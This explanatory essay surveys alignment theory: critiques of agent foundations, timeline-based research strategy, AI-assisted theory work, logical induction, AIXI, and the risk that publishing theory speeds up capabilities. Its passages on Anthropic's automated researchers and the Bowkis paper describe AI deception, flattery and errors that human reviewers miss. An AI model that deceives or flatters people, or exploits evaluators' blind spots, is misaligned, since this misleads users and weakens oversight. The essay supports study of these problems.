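Critics say that agent foundations researchers prepared for the wrong kind of AI. Before LLMs, much of the field seemed to assume that designers could separate an AI's goals and decision-making from its model of the world, and could attach the same goals to a different world model. These researchers also seemed to expect the decision-making part to be short enough for people to understand, and to approach some ideal theory of choice as AI improved. But training an LLM produces the goals, decision-making and world model together in one network. Nobody knows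 how to separate out the part that makes decisions, and larger models have not become easier to understand.

This objection applies more strongly to some theoretical work than to the rest. We can describe a taxi driver by her destination and her knowledge of the streets, even though the two can't be physically separated in her brain. Similarly, a theorem about what an agent with certain goals will do might apply to an LLM that behaves like such an agent, even if goals and knowledge are tangled together in its network. But a design that involves putting the right goals into a machine requires a distinct place in the machine to put them. Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out its user's values and then adopts them faces this objection.

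The objection is serious if LLMs are the systems that reach human-level reasoning, but weaker if Byrnes is right that AGI will use model-based reinforcement learning, because engineers may then build the world model and the source of reward as separate parts. The older theory could fit such a system better than it fits an LLM.

Some researchers in the field reply that the critics have misdescribed their work. They want to understand agency in general, including in people and current AI, and they say that most of them don't spend their time on idealised superintelligence. One of them offered a successful prediction based on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that, like AIXI, considers every program that fits the data and favours the shorter ones. If LLMs learn from their prompts in roughly this way, they should be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without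 special training, and apparently they are. The researcher admits that the connection is loose. The prediction also concerns how LLMs learn, so it does little to answer the objection about goals.

### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair argues that his kind of research doesn't need experiments. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does could be fatal. He also doesn't think current models display what he is trying to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. His example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, in which Turing worked out without experiments what computers can and can't do.

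A critic replied in the comments that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat formal definition, and agency may not have one. The critic also pointed out that Altair does have agents to study, namely people and LLMs. Researchers have to study them to find out how closely either fits a mathematical definition of an agent. If the theory doesn't explain anything about people or LLMs, there is little reason to trust it about AGI.

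Another commenter defended Altair by listing important ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists came to trust those ideas only after observation confirmed or corrected them.

The critic has the better argument about whether a definition fits the world. Altair also cites cosmology and nuclear physics as fields that got difficult things right without practising on the real thing, but cosmologists had telescopes and nuclear physicists had years of laboratory measurements. Turing's case helps him more, because Alonzo Church had defined computation in a completely different way and the two definitions covered exactly the same calculations. This gave mathematicians good reason to think they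 had found the right concept. Agent foundations has no comparable agreement yet, and Altair's comparison would be much more convincing if several independent definitions of agency proved equivalent.

### How to divide effort between early and late AGI

Benson-Tilsen thinks the field neglects the possibility that AGI takes longer than ten years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that this neglect could occur even if everyone's forecast were correct. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of taking more than 30, and every funder supports the projects at the top of the same list. Nearly all of those projects will be aimed at the next ten years. A project that would take 30 years to help gets no funding, despite a 20% chance that there will be time for it. Researchers then stop proposing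 such projects, and funders see so few good ones that they don't notice the gap.

He also thinks nobody will solve alignment well enough if AGI arrives within five years. He says people who can't help in that case should stop worrying about it and work on something slower.

People who expect AGI soon reply that work aimed at early AGI can achieve more. They argue that each person working on AI safety matters more now because there are fewer of them than there probably will be later, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. They also think AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, so there is more risk to reduce. They expect most work aimed at early AGI to remain useful if AGI comes late, but are less confident that work aimed at late AGI would be useful if it came early.

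These are good reasons to put most effort into short timelines, but not all of it. Suppose early and late AGI are equally likely, work on the early case has three times the leverage, and each doubling of effort on either case adds the same amount of benefit as the doubling before it. If *x* is the share of effort that goes to the early case, the total benefit is proportional to

3 log *x* + log(1 − *x*)

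This is highest when *x* is 75%, so a quarter of the effort should still go to the late case. Benson-Tilsen wants only some people to work on the longer term, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

The argument from leverage is also weaker for slow theoretical work. A programme that needs fifteen years does no good if AGI arrives in five, however neglected the subject is. But someone who sees a one-in-five chance of AGI within five years should discount the expected benefit of a five-year programme by only about a fifth.

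Whether work on early AGI stays useful depends on what kind of AGI people eventually build. A method for detecting lies in LLMs will probably still help in 2045 if AGI is an improved LLM, but much of today's work on LLMs may be of little use if AGI uses an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. The claim that short-timeline work transfers well therefore partly depends on the few-insights view.

Funders are no longer neglecting theory as a whole. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. But this doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because Resolution is working to a timetable of two or three years. The field may need to keep going until 2060, so it needs beginners, but Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. It also worries that hiring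 experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for beginners.

### AI as a theorist's assistant

Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, told an interviewer he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He works on theory anyway because he hopes AI can do much of it. Resolution argues that frontier models can now make real theoretical progress, and that theory gives researchers an extra way to reject bad ideas, because they can attempt proofs as well as run experiments.

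In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked how useful AI already was for this work (*AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*). A researcher who works with the theorist David Lorell replied that Lorell tries to hand something to an LLM at least once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts they needed. Occasionally a model completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, the models were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

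A later exchange about two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, left the question open. Both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and AI had greatly sped up the pair's programming. This is one small team's experience, and it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts.

A newer paper, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026), studies agents whose present and future selves work against each other. Its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". This is some evidence that AI can usefully help with alignment theory, but it doesn't show that an AI chose the problem or the concepts.

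Success in pure mathematics may not carry over to alignment theory. OpenAI reported in the summer that an early version of Astra had solved ten mathematical problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, with computer-checkable proofs (Willison, 2026). Thomas Bloom called the results big news but noted that the system drew on more than a century of accumulated theory (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities*, 2026). Alignment theorists have no such store of settled definitions and methods. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

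### Anthropic's automated researchers

In an August 2026 experiment, AI did alignment research well, but the research was empirical. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again.

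The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the results from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements were often far from complete. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

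The agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled, and took about six hours on average to do so. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on a broad safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

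All of this worked because people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have no target to improve against for a failure too new or too rare to have a test. A large part of alignment theorists' work is trying to find such failures and define precisely what would count as avoiding them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that part is difficult to automate. The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether it was done correctly, as with a proof. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what a safety experiment implies about a much more powerful AI is one of these. If developers train an AI on human approval of such judgements, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

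Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten safety studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-made research to share more hidden assumptions than human research, because copies of one model would do much of it. Two of the paper's four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, so they know the risk it is taking.

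A proof can be clearly right or wrong even when choosing what to prove is a matter of judgment, so AI will probably speed up some parts of a theorist's work much more than others. If AI took over half of the work in a 20-year programme and did it instantly, the programme would still take ten years. Saving those ten years could matter a great deal under the insight-gap view. For the programme to finish in the three years that Irving may have, AI would need to take over at least 85% of the work, including much of the work of choosing definitions.

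If the few-insights view is right, LLMs should eventually become good at that too, but perhaps only shortly before they become dangerous. Theorists would then have to judge unfamiliar arguments quickly, including some produced by the kind of system whose safety was in question.

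## How alignment theory could speed up AI capabilities

A theorem proved in time to make AI safer could also help companies make AI more capable. Alignment researchers call this unintended speedup a capability externality. The worry is reasonable, but many steps separate a published proof from a change in what a commercial AI system can do, and usually at least one of them fails.

### From a theorem to a product

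If the mathematician publishes her theorem about revising concepts, other people first have to understand it, which may take years if her definitions are unfamiliar. Then someone has to see a use for it. An engineer might notice that models keep applying a concept after evidence contradicts it, and that her theorem describes a better way to behave. The engineer still needs an algorithm that does this in a reasonable time, keeps working in a very large model, and outperforms the cruder methods that laboratories have been tuning for years. Finally, a developer has to risk an expensive training run on it.

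Some theorems do lead to practical systems. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. By the mid-1990s, he and Yoav Freund had developed AdaBoost, a simple algorithm that trains a series of weak predictors, gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to build a face detector fast enough for live video. This took a little over ten years, and the people involved were trying to make the idea useful.

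Most theorems don't get nearly that far, usually because they don't lead to a practical algorithm. A mathematician can prove how an ideal reasoner would behave without giving a method that a real computer could finish running. Of the ideas that do become algorithms, many work on small problems but lose to simpler methods on large ones. Getting an algorithm adopted is easy by comparison, because companies have a strong reason to use one that brings a large and reliable gain.

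Theory can also come too late to matter. Engineers often find a method by trial and error before anyone can explain why it works, though a later explanation may help them improve it.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

In 2018, MIRI announced a policy of keeping most of its results private. Its executive director, Nate Soares, used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether MIRI's research would speed up capabilities.

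The harmless comparison is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Take a computer that keeps only two decimal places. It stores 1/3 as 0.33, and when it multiplies this by three it gets 0.99, with no warning that the answer is slightly wrong. With interval arithmetic, it stores 1/3 as a pair of bounds and gets

3 × [0.33, 0.34] = [0.99, 1.02]

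This interval contains the true answer, 1. If the computer then takes the square root of both ends, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, it gets [0.99, 1.01], which also contains the true answer. This takes about twice the work but gives a guarantee about the error. Someone who needs that guarantee will accept the extra work, but nobody would use the method to make a program faster. Soares observes that discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications behind modern AI.

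Probability theory is the more worrying comparison. Soares points out that it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and that researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory doesn't itself classify pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a network that does without thinking much about probability.

LLM pretraining is a good example of this influence. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking logarithms changes the product into a sum:

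−log *p*(text) = −log *p*(token 1) − log *p*(token 2 | token 1) − …

So when developers lower the average of −log *p*, they are looking for the model that makes the training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s for quite different purposes.

Soares thought MIRI's work might make alignment possible without changing how anyone builds AI, or it might give capability researchers new directions to explore. He didn't think anyone could reliably tell in advance which would happen, because nobody knows which other ideas an insight will lead to.

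He also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone outside MIRI. His example is Michael Faraday, who recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Other scientists could build on his work quickly only after James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. This suggests the danger grows as a theory gets better. Developers can't apply a safety theory until it is clear, general and easy to teach, and by then capability researchers can use it too.

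Some results fall between these two extremes. A proof that debate makes an AI answer honestly resembles interval arithmetic, because it adds a guarantee to something developers can already do. But training models to debate might also make them reason better.

### What logical induction does

Logical induction is the best case for testing these worries, because MIRI worried about its dangers before publishing it and ten years have passed since then. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. (Benson-Tilsen is the same researcher who argued against Demski in 2025.)

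A person can be uncertain how a coin landed because she hasn't seen it, and thinking won't tell her. She can also be uncertain whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though she could find out by calculating. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this second kind of uncertainty. It requires her to be at least as sure of anything that follows logically from a statement as she is of the statement itself. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so she would have to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having done the calculation.

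Mathematicians routinely handle uncertainty about unproved conjectures, and many are confident that particular ones are true. According to Soares, nobody before 2016 could write down a theory of how to do this in principle.

*New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the result, explains that researchers already had simple algorithms for two parts of the problem. One could recognise patterns in what is provable, for example that a program can't output both 3 and 4. The other could recognise statistical patterns, for example that the digits of π look random. The two algorithms seemed incompatible, and Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to combine their abilities.

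### A market in mathematical claims

The algorithm imitates a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that will be worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement, so a price of 30 cents means 30%. The traders are computer programs, and they include every trading strategy that can run in polynomial time (the number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n). A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues call the market a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

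A logical inductor's other properties follow from the condition that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its market while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market prices "this program outputs 3" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1, because the program can't output both. The trader gains at least 30 cents without running the program. If the market kept making this mistake with new programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to stop making it.

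A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If the market keeps selling shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for 5 cents, a trader who buys them all makes an average profit of 5 cents a share, because about one share in ten will pay $1. If the price stays at 15 cents, another trader can profit by selling. Unless some fast program can predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

A logical inductor can also learn to rely on a good source. MIRI's example is a mathematician such as Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. The inductor starts assigning them high probabilities long before it could verify them. It also learns to expect that its later probabilities will be more accurate than its present ones.

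To build such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues put the traders in a list. On day *n*, the algorithm takes the first *n* traders, gives them budgets so that none can lose too much, and combines them into one large trader in which those further down the list count for less. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Over all the days together, the gains stay below

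1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar

If any trader could gain without limit, the large trader would too, because it gets a fixed share of that trader's gains and the budgets limit the other traders' losses. So no trader can exploit the market.

Such prices always exist. We can define a rule that raises the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. A theorem of topology guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

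### What it costs to run

The theorem doesn't identify those prices, so the algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that works. If the large trader trades on only 20 statements, the algorithm must check about a million combinations of true and false for each list. If it considered only prices in whole cents, there would be 101²⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁰, possible lists. A useful logical inductor would need to handle far more than 20 statements.

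Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They prove that no logical inductor has a computable limit on how long it takes to become confident in a theorem. With such a limit, a program could determine whether any statement is provable by running the inductor for that long and checking the statement's price. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can determine this for every statement.

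The algorithm also has no way to prioritize some statements over others. An engineer may want to know whether one particular program has a bug, but logical induction spreads its effort over every statement in the language. "Logical Induction" states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The paper compares its result to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, rather than to belief propagation, the efficient algorithm that Byrnes uses as his example of a late discovery.

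### Whether anyone has used it

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member quoted in Soares's 2018 update, recalls that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. She finds this striking because the result involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Two years after the release, Soares wrote that it was not unreasonable to fear that insights of this kind could lead to new capabilities, although he admitted that some of MIRI's fears had looked silly on reflection.

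MIRI's announcement says logical inductors could point towards new ensemble methods for mathematical reasoning, just as Solomonoff induction "gave rise to" the ensemble methods that engineers use today. An ensemble method combines the predictions of many experts and gives more weight to those with better records. In a logical inductor, the experts, called traders, look at the combined prediction and try to profit from its mistakes. A trader that notices different prices for a statement and its double negation can correct the market without understanding the statement.

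That precedent is weaker than MIRI's announcement suggests. *Logical Induction* says only that Solomonoff's basic approach is now commonplace in statistics and machine learning. This resemblance doesn't show that engineers got the idea from Solomonoff. AdaBoost, one of the most successful ensemble methods, came out of a separate theory of learning that Valiant started.

Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and no publicly known AI system has drawn on it since. The best-documented work that builds on it is also theoretical. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extend the approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, for agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. They also prove what strategies such agents can settle on when they play games against each other. In *Abram Demski*,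 his profile for the research training programme MATS, Demski explains that he now uses logical induction to model trust. One inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents progress by AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

Some researchers suspect that LLMs do something like logical induction when they learn from a prompt. Even if that is true, developers didn't design LLMs to do this, so the theory would describe a capability that engineers had already produced.

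A practical version of logical induction would be useful. *Logical Induction* proves that, under certain conditions, about 30% of the statements to which a logical inductor gives a probability of 30% turn out to be true. Current models are less well calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and found that it greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, though it could pick out the promising ones to some extent. A model that could predict which problems it would solve would waste much less computing on the others. But a laboratory can work on this without a logical inductor, by having the model predict its own success on problems with checkable answers and rewarding accurate predictions. As long as ordinary training like this might work, few engineers will put much effort into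 reducing the computation that logical induction requires.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a different risk. Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Krueger discuss logical inductors as a model of reasoning with limited resources. They consider the possibility that a working theory of such reasoning would make some machine-learning experiments unnecessary. If a company could calculate which of ten designs would learn best, it could skip nine training runs. The theory would then speed up capabilities without being part of any product. No existing theory of reasoning is nearly that accurate, and logical induction doesn't attempt to predict how neural networks learn.

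### AIXI and the people who studied it

AIXI, the ideal agent that Kosoy's theory starts from, is even further from a practical algorithm. It gives each program that might describe its world a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with about 1,000 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It then discards the programs that predict wrongly. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

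Around 2010, Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter, David Silver and two colleagues built a scaled-down version of AIXI. It used a much smaller family of predictors instead of the set of all programs, and a random sample of possible futures instead of perfect planning. The agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience alone. So AIXI led to a working algorithm, but that algorithm never became a leading AI system. It also owed much of its success to existing methods. Its prediction technique came from data compression, and Go programs already used its sampling technique.

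A different claim is that AIXI influenced AI through the people who studied it. One researcher who now works on the safety of AIXI-like agents concedes that fears about capabilities are "not entirely unfounded". The researcher says some would argue that people who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations played key roles at the labs that scaled up AI.

Some evidence supports this. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Veness later worked there too, and Silver led its work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, and LLMs came from work on predicting and translating text. Neither needed AIXI's mathematics. AIXI may have given Legg a precise idea of what general intelligence would be, and more confidence that it was worth trying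 to build. That could have greatly affected the history of AI, but nobody has shown that without AIXI, DeepMind would have been founded later or done different work. The stronger claim, that studying AIXI helped shape the scaling laboratories, remains unverified.

LLMs might also make AIXI easier to approximate. In an online discussion of research on AIXI's safety, a reader suggested having an LLM propose the possible actions and write the programs that calculate reward. The researchers had already thought of something similar. Once a powerful tool is available, people can quickly see a possible use for a theory, although making it run well would still be hard.

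### The objection to the Alignment Research Center's programme

Another worry is theory that explains existing models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. With a good enough explanation, developers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if that was too rare to appear in tests.

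A reader objected that the programme is clearly dual-use. If researchers can find a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI accomplishes some mental feat, they can probably build an AI that does it much more efficiently. For example, if someone discovers that a network with a million adjustable numbers has learned to add, they can replace the whole network with a tiny circuit. Nobody needs a new way to add, but a similar discovery about how an LLM proves theorems could be very valuable to a laboratory.

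The objection depends on the explanation being short, but a long explanation can also help with safety. It could be about as large as the network and usable only by another program, but still give a reliable estimate of how often the network fails. A safety explanation could also cover only one rare behaviour. Neither kind would show an engineer how to build a smaller model.

Developers already make cheaper models by training a small network to imitate a large one, which doesn't require understanding either network. Even a short explanation from ARC's work would speed up capabilities only if it led to larger savings than imitation does. That could happen if the explanation revealed a general method of reasoning that engineers could improve or use elsewhere. In that case the objection would be right, and the same discovery would make the explanation both scientifically important and dangerous.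 But researchers can't yet explain most of what large models do, even at length, so the objection describes a possible result of future success.

### How strong the historical evidence is

Soares says there is "strong historical precedent" for deep scientific insights leading to unexpected practical applications. AdaBoost and maximum likelihood are two examples. They show that theory can advance capabilities, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because successes are easy to remember and nobody keeps a list of the theorems about learning and reasoning that engineers never used.

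RLHF is the clearest example of alignment research speeding up capabilities. Christiano and other researchers concerned about safety helped develop it, and it later helped make ChatGPT a useful product. But their 2017 work was experimental from the start. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, so they never had to turn a theorem into an algorithm, which is difficult. Although RLHF is good evidence that safety research can speed up capabilities, it is much weaker evidence that a theorem about ideal agents would.

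There is no confirmed public case of an agent foundations theorem making a leading AI system more capable, only worries that this could happen and a few researchers' careers that hint at it. But the public record is incomplete, because companies don't publish everything they use and MIRI withheld most of its later results, including any it thought were dangerous. Ten years is also a short time for theory to affect practice, given how long it took for maximum likelihood to be used in LLMs.

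Even if each result has only a small chance of reaching a product, those chances can add up over a whole research programme. Suppose a theorem has to pass five obstacles on its way to a product, with an even chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent theorems does so is about 47%. If the chance at each obstacle is only one in five, the figure for 20 theorems falls to about 0.6%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and there are too few historical cases to find out.

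## How each forecast changes the danger of publishing theory

Publishing an idea can bring dangerous AI forward only if the lack of that idea is holding AI back. A builder whose roof tiles arrive a month early won't finish the house any sooner if the walls aren't up. Project managers call the steps that set the finishing date the critical path, and speeding up any other step doesn't change that date.

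Under the insight-gap view, dangerous AI can't arrive until someone finds the missing idea. If the mathematician's theorem about revising concepts supplies it, dangerous AI arrives earlier by however long other people would have taken to find it. Under the few-insights view, the date depends on chips, data and engineering. An engineer might still use her theorem, but it would be one of the many improvements laboratories make every year and would hardly change the date. Most theorems never lead to a practical algorithm under either view, so the forecast matters mainly for the few that do.

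### MIRI's version and Byrnes's

Nate Soares made a version of this argument in 2018, when he explained why MIRI would keep most of its results private. He worried less about giving capability researchers new directions if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how companies built it. If AGI was many years away, capability researchers could take the same ideas in directions MIRI never intended.

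People at MIRI disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares refused to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. This seems sensible, because MIRI can publish a withheld result later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't withdraw a published one that turns out to be dangerous.

Steven Byrnes's argument against publishing depends on what kind of system AGI will be, and only indirectly on when it will arrive. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says that if AGI will be quite different from an LLM, the critical path to it is now better algorithms. So he asks AI researchers not to publish ideas or software that could help build AGI, and asks their managers not to base pay, hiring and promotion on open publication. He points out that private companies in almost every other industry publish far less, and gives SpaceX as an example. He doesn't expect his appeal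 to gain much time, and he accepts that some results help alignment enough to justify publishing them.

Soares's and Byrnes's reasoning can lead to different answers. Suppose an idea is missing but someone will find it within three years, as Scott Alexander thinks quite possible. A theorem published today has little time to do harm on Soares's reasoning, but it could still be the missing idea on Byrnes's. Byrnes has the better argument here, since three years is long enough to use an idea that people are already looking for.

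Soares's version works better if no idea is missing but progress is slow, for example because AI needs years of practice in each profession, as Tom Reed argues. A theorem that led to an AI able to learn on the job could then save most of those years. So an idea is dangerous to publish if it offers companies a faster route to AGI, even if they would have reached AGI without it.

### Whether existing hardware would be enough

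Byrnes's argument also requires that the hardware for AGI already exists. If AGI needed computers that nobody will have until 2036, it would make no difference whether someone published the missing idea this year or in 2030.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end 2023 gaming PC could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes somebody has found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient.

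Byrnes starts his estimate with the brain, where neurons send each other roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation to imitate each signal, it needs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The graphics card in the PC, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Byrnes thinks the computer needs perhaps 100 times fewer, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm without simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also estimates that what a brain has learned would fit into 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes.

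A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the number of signals but objected to the comparison with the graphics card. The card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, meaning most connections are inactive at any given moment, and graphics cards are much less efficient at sparse work.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher figure at the time, even though their standard was less demanding than von Neumann. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3,600 gaming cards at full speed. Byrnes thinks this was too high by a factor of at least 3,000. The disagreement hardly affects the critical path, because large AI companies already own far more than 3,600 cards and could run an AGI on either estimate. It does affect whether a hobbyist could run one or only a well-funded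 organisation could.

Training is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. He notes that training an LLM takes about ten million times more computing, relative to running it, than "training" a brain does, and he has no great explanation for the difference. A human lifetime of thought takes very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. If the new machine learned as inefficiently as an LLM, training it would take ten million times as many, or 3 × 10³⁰, far beyond any training run so far. Hardware would then limit progress again. So Byrnes's claim that existing hardware is enough depends on the missing idea making machines learn about as efficiently as people. He expects that it will, and anyone who sees LLMs' need for data as a sign of a missing idea has some reason to agree.

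In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guesses that a new AI approach would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Most of the hard work would come earlier, while the approach still looked useless beside LLMs. If he is right, turning the finished idea into a dangerous machine would take little more work, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to do it once the method was known.

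If Byrnes is right, a theorem could contribute a great deal to the next kind of AI for years before it improved any product. That makes it less reassuring that no agent foundations theorem is known to have improved a leading AI system.

### Pausing large training runs

Byrnes uses the same argument against a pause on large training runs, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for in 2023. He thought a pause would probably be good if AGI will be an LLM, but probably counterproductive if it will be something quite different. He guessed that building larger models and searching for better algorithms compete for effort, so a limit on size would speed up the search. A pause would also make it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so more groups could take part. They would have to compete on algorithms because nobody could win with a bigger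 model.

One reader replied that LLMs help people write code and do research faster, so a pause on LLMs would slow the search for new algorithms too. Byrnes agreed that this favoured a pause. He added that researchers might be able to find better algorithms only by trying them in very large runs, and that a pause might reduce the profits that companies spend on research. He still thought, without much confidence, that a pause would probably speed up progress on algorithms. The reader doubted it, because plenty of people already work on algorithms and a pause might not add many more. Byrnes also worried that if a pause came to look like an overreaction, the next one would be harder to get, while the reader thought that the first pause would be useful practice.

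Newer research partly supports the reader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) discusses an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's small experiments with important innovations from that period accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

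The transformer is the main example of an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer needed about 6 times less computing than the LSTM, the design it replaced, in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. The paper estimates a 21,400-fold gain from all algorithms between 2017 and 2025, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) probably depends on scale as well, because a small model rarely produces a correct answer to reward. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back algorithmic progress more than people had thought.

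That conclusion is reasonable for LLMs, but the figure of 155 doesn't fully address Byrnes's concern. It covers only how much the algorithms people actually invented would save in small runs. Byrnes is worried about what researchers would have invented if they had been unable to build larger models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of what researchers do when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* notes that export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek needed fewer chip-hours partly because it used better algorithms, as Byrnes would predict. But the algorithms that helped most work best at large scale, which fits Forethought's account.

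A cap would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing. Forethought discusses a proposed international limit of 10²⁴ operations, whose designers assume that the computing needed falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a best guess of twentyfold for the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. At the threefold rate, a training run at the cap could achieve in a little over four years what now takes 100 times as much computing. At the twentyfold rate, reaching that point would take about a year and a half. These figures may overstate the problem, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and a cap would prevent new large models from being built.

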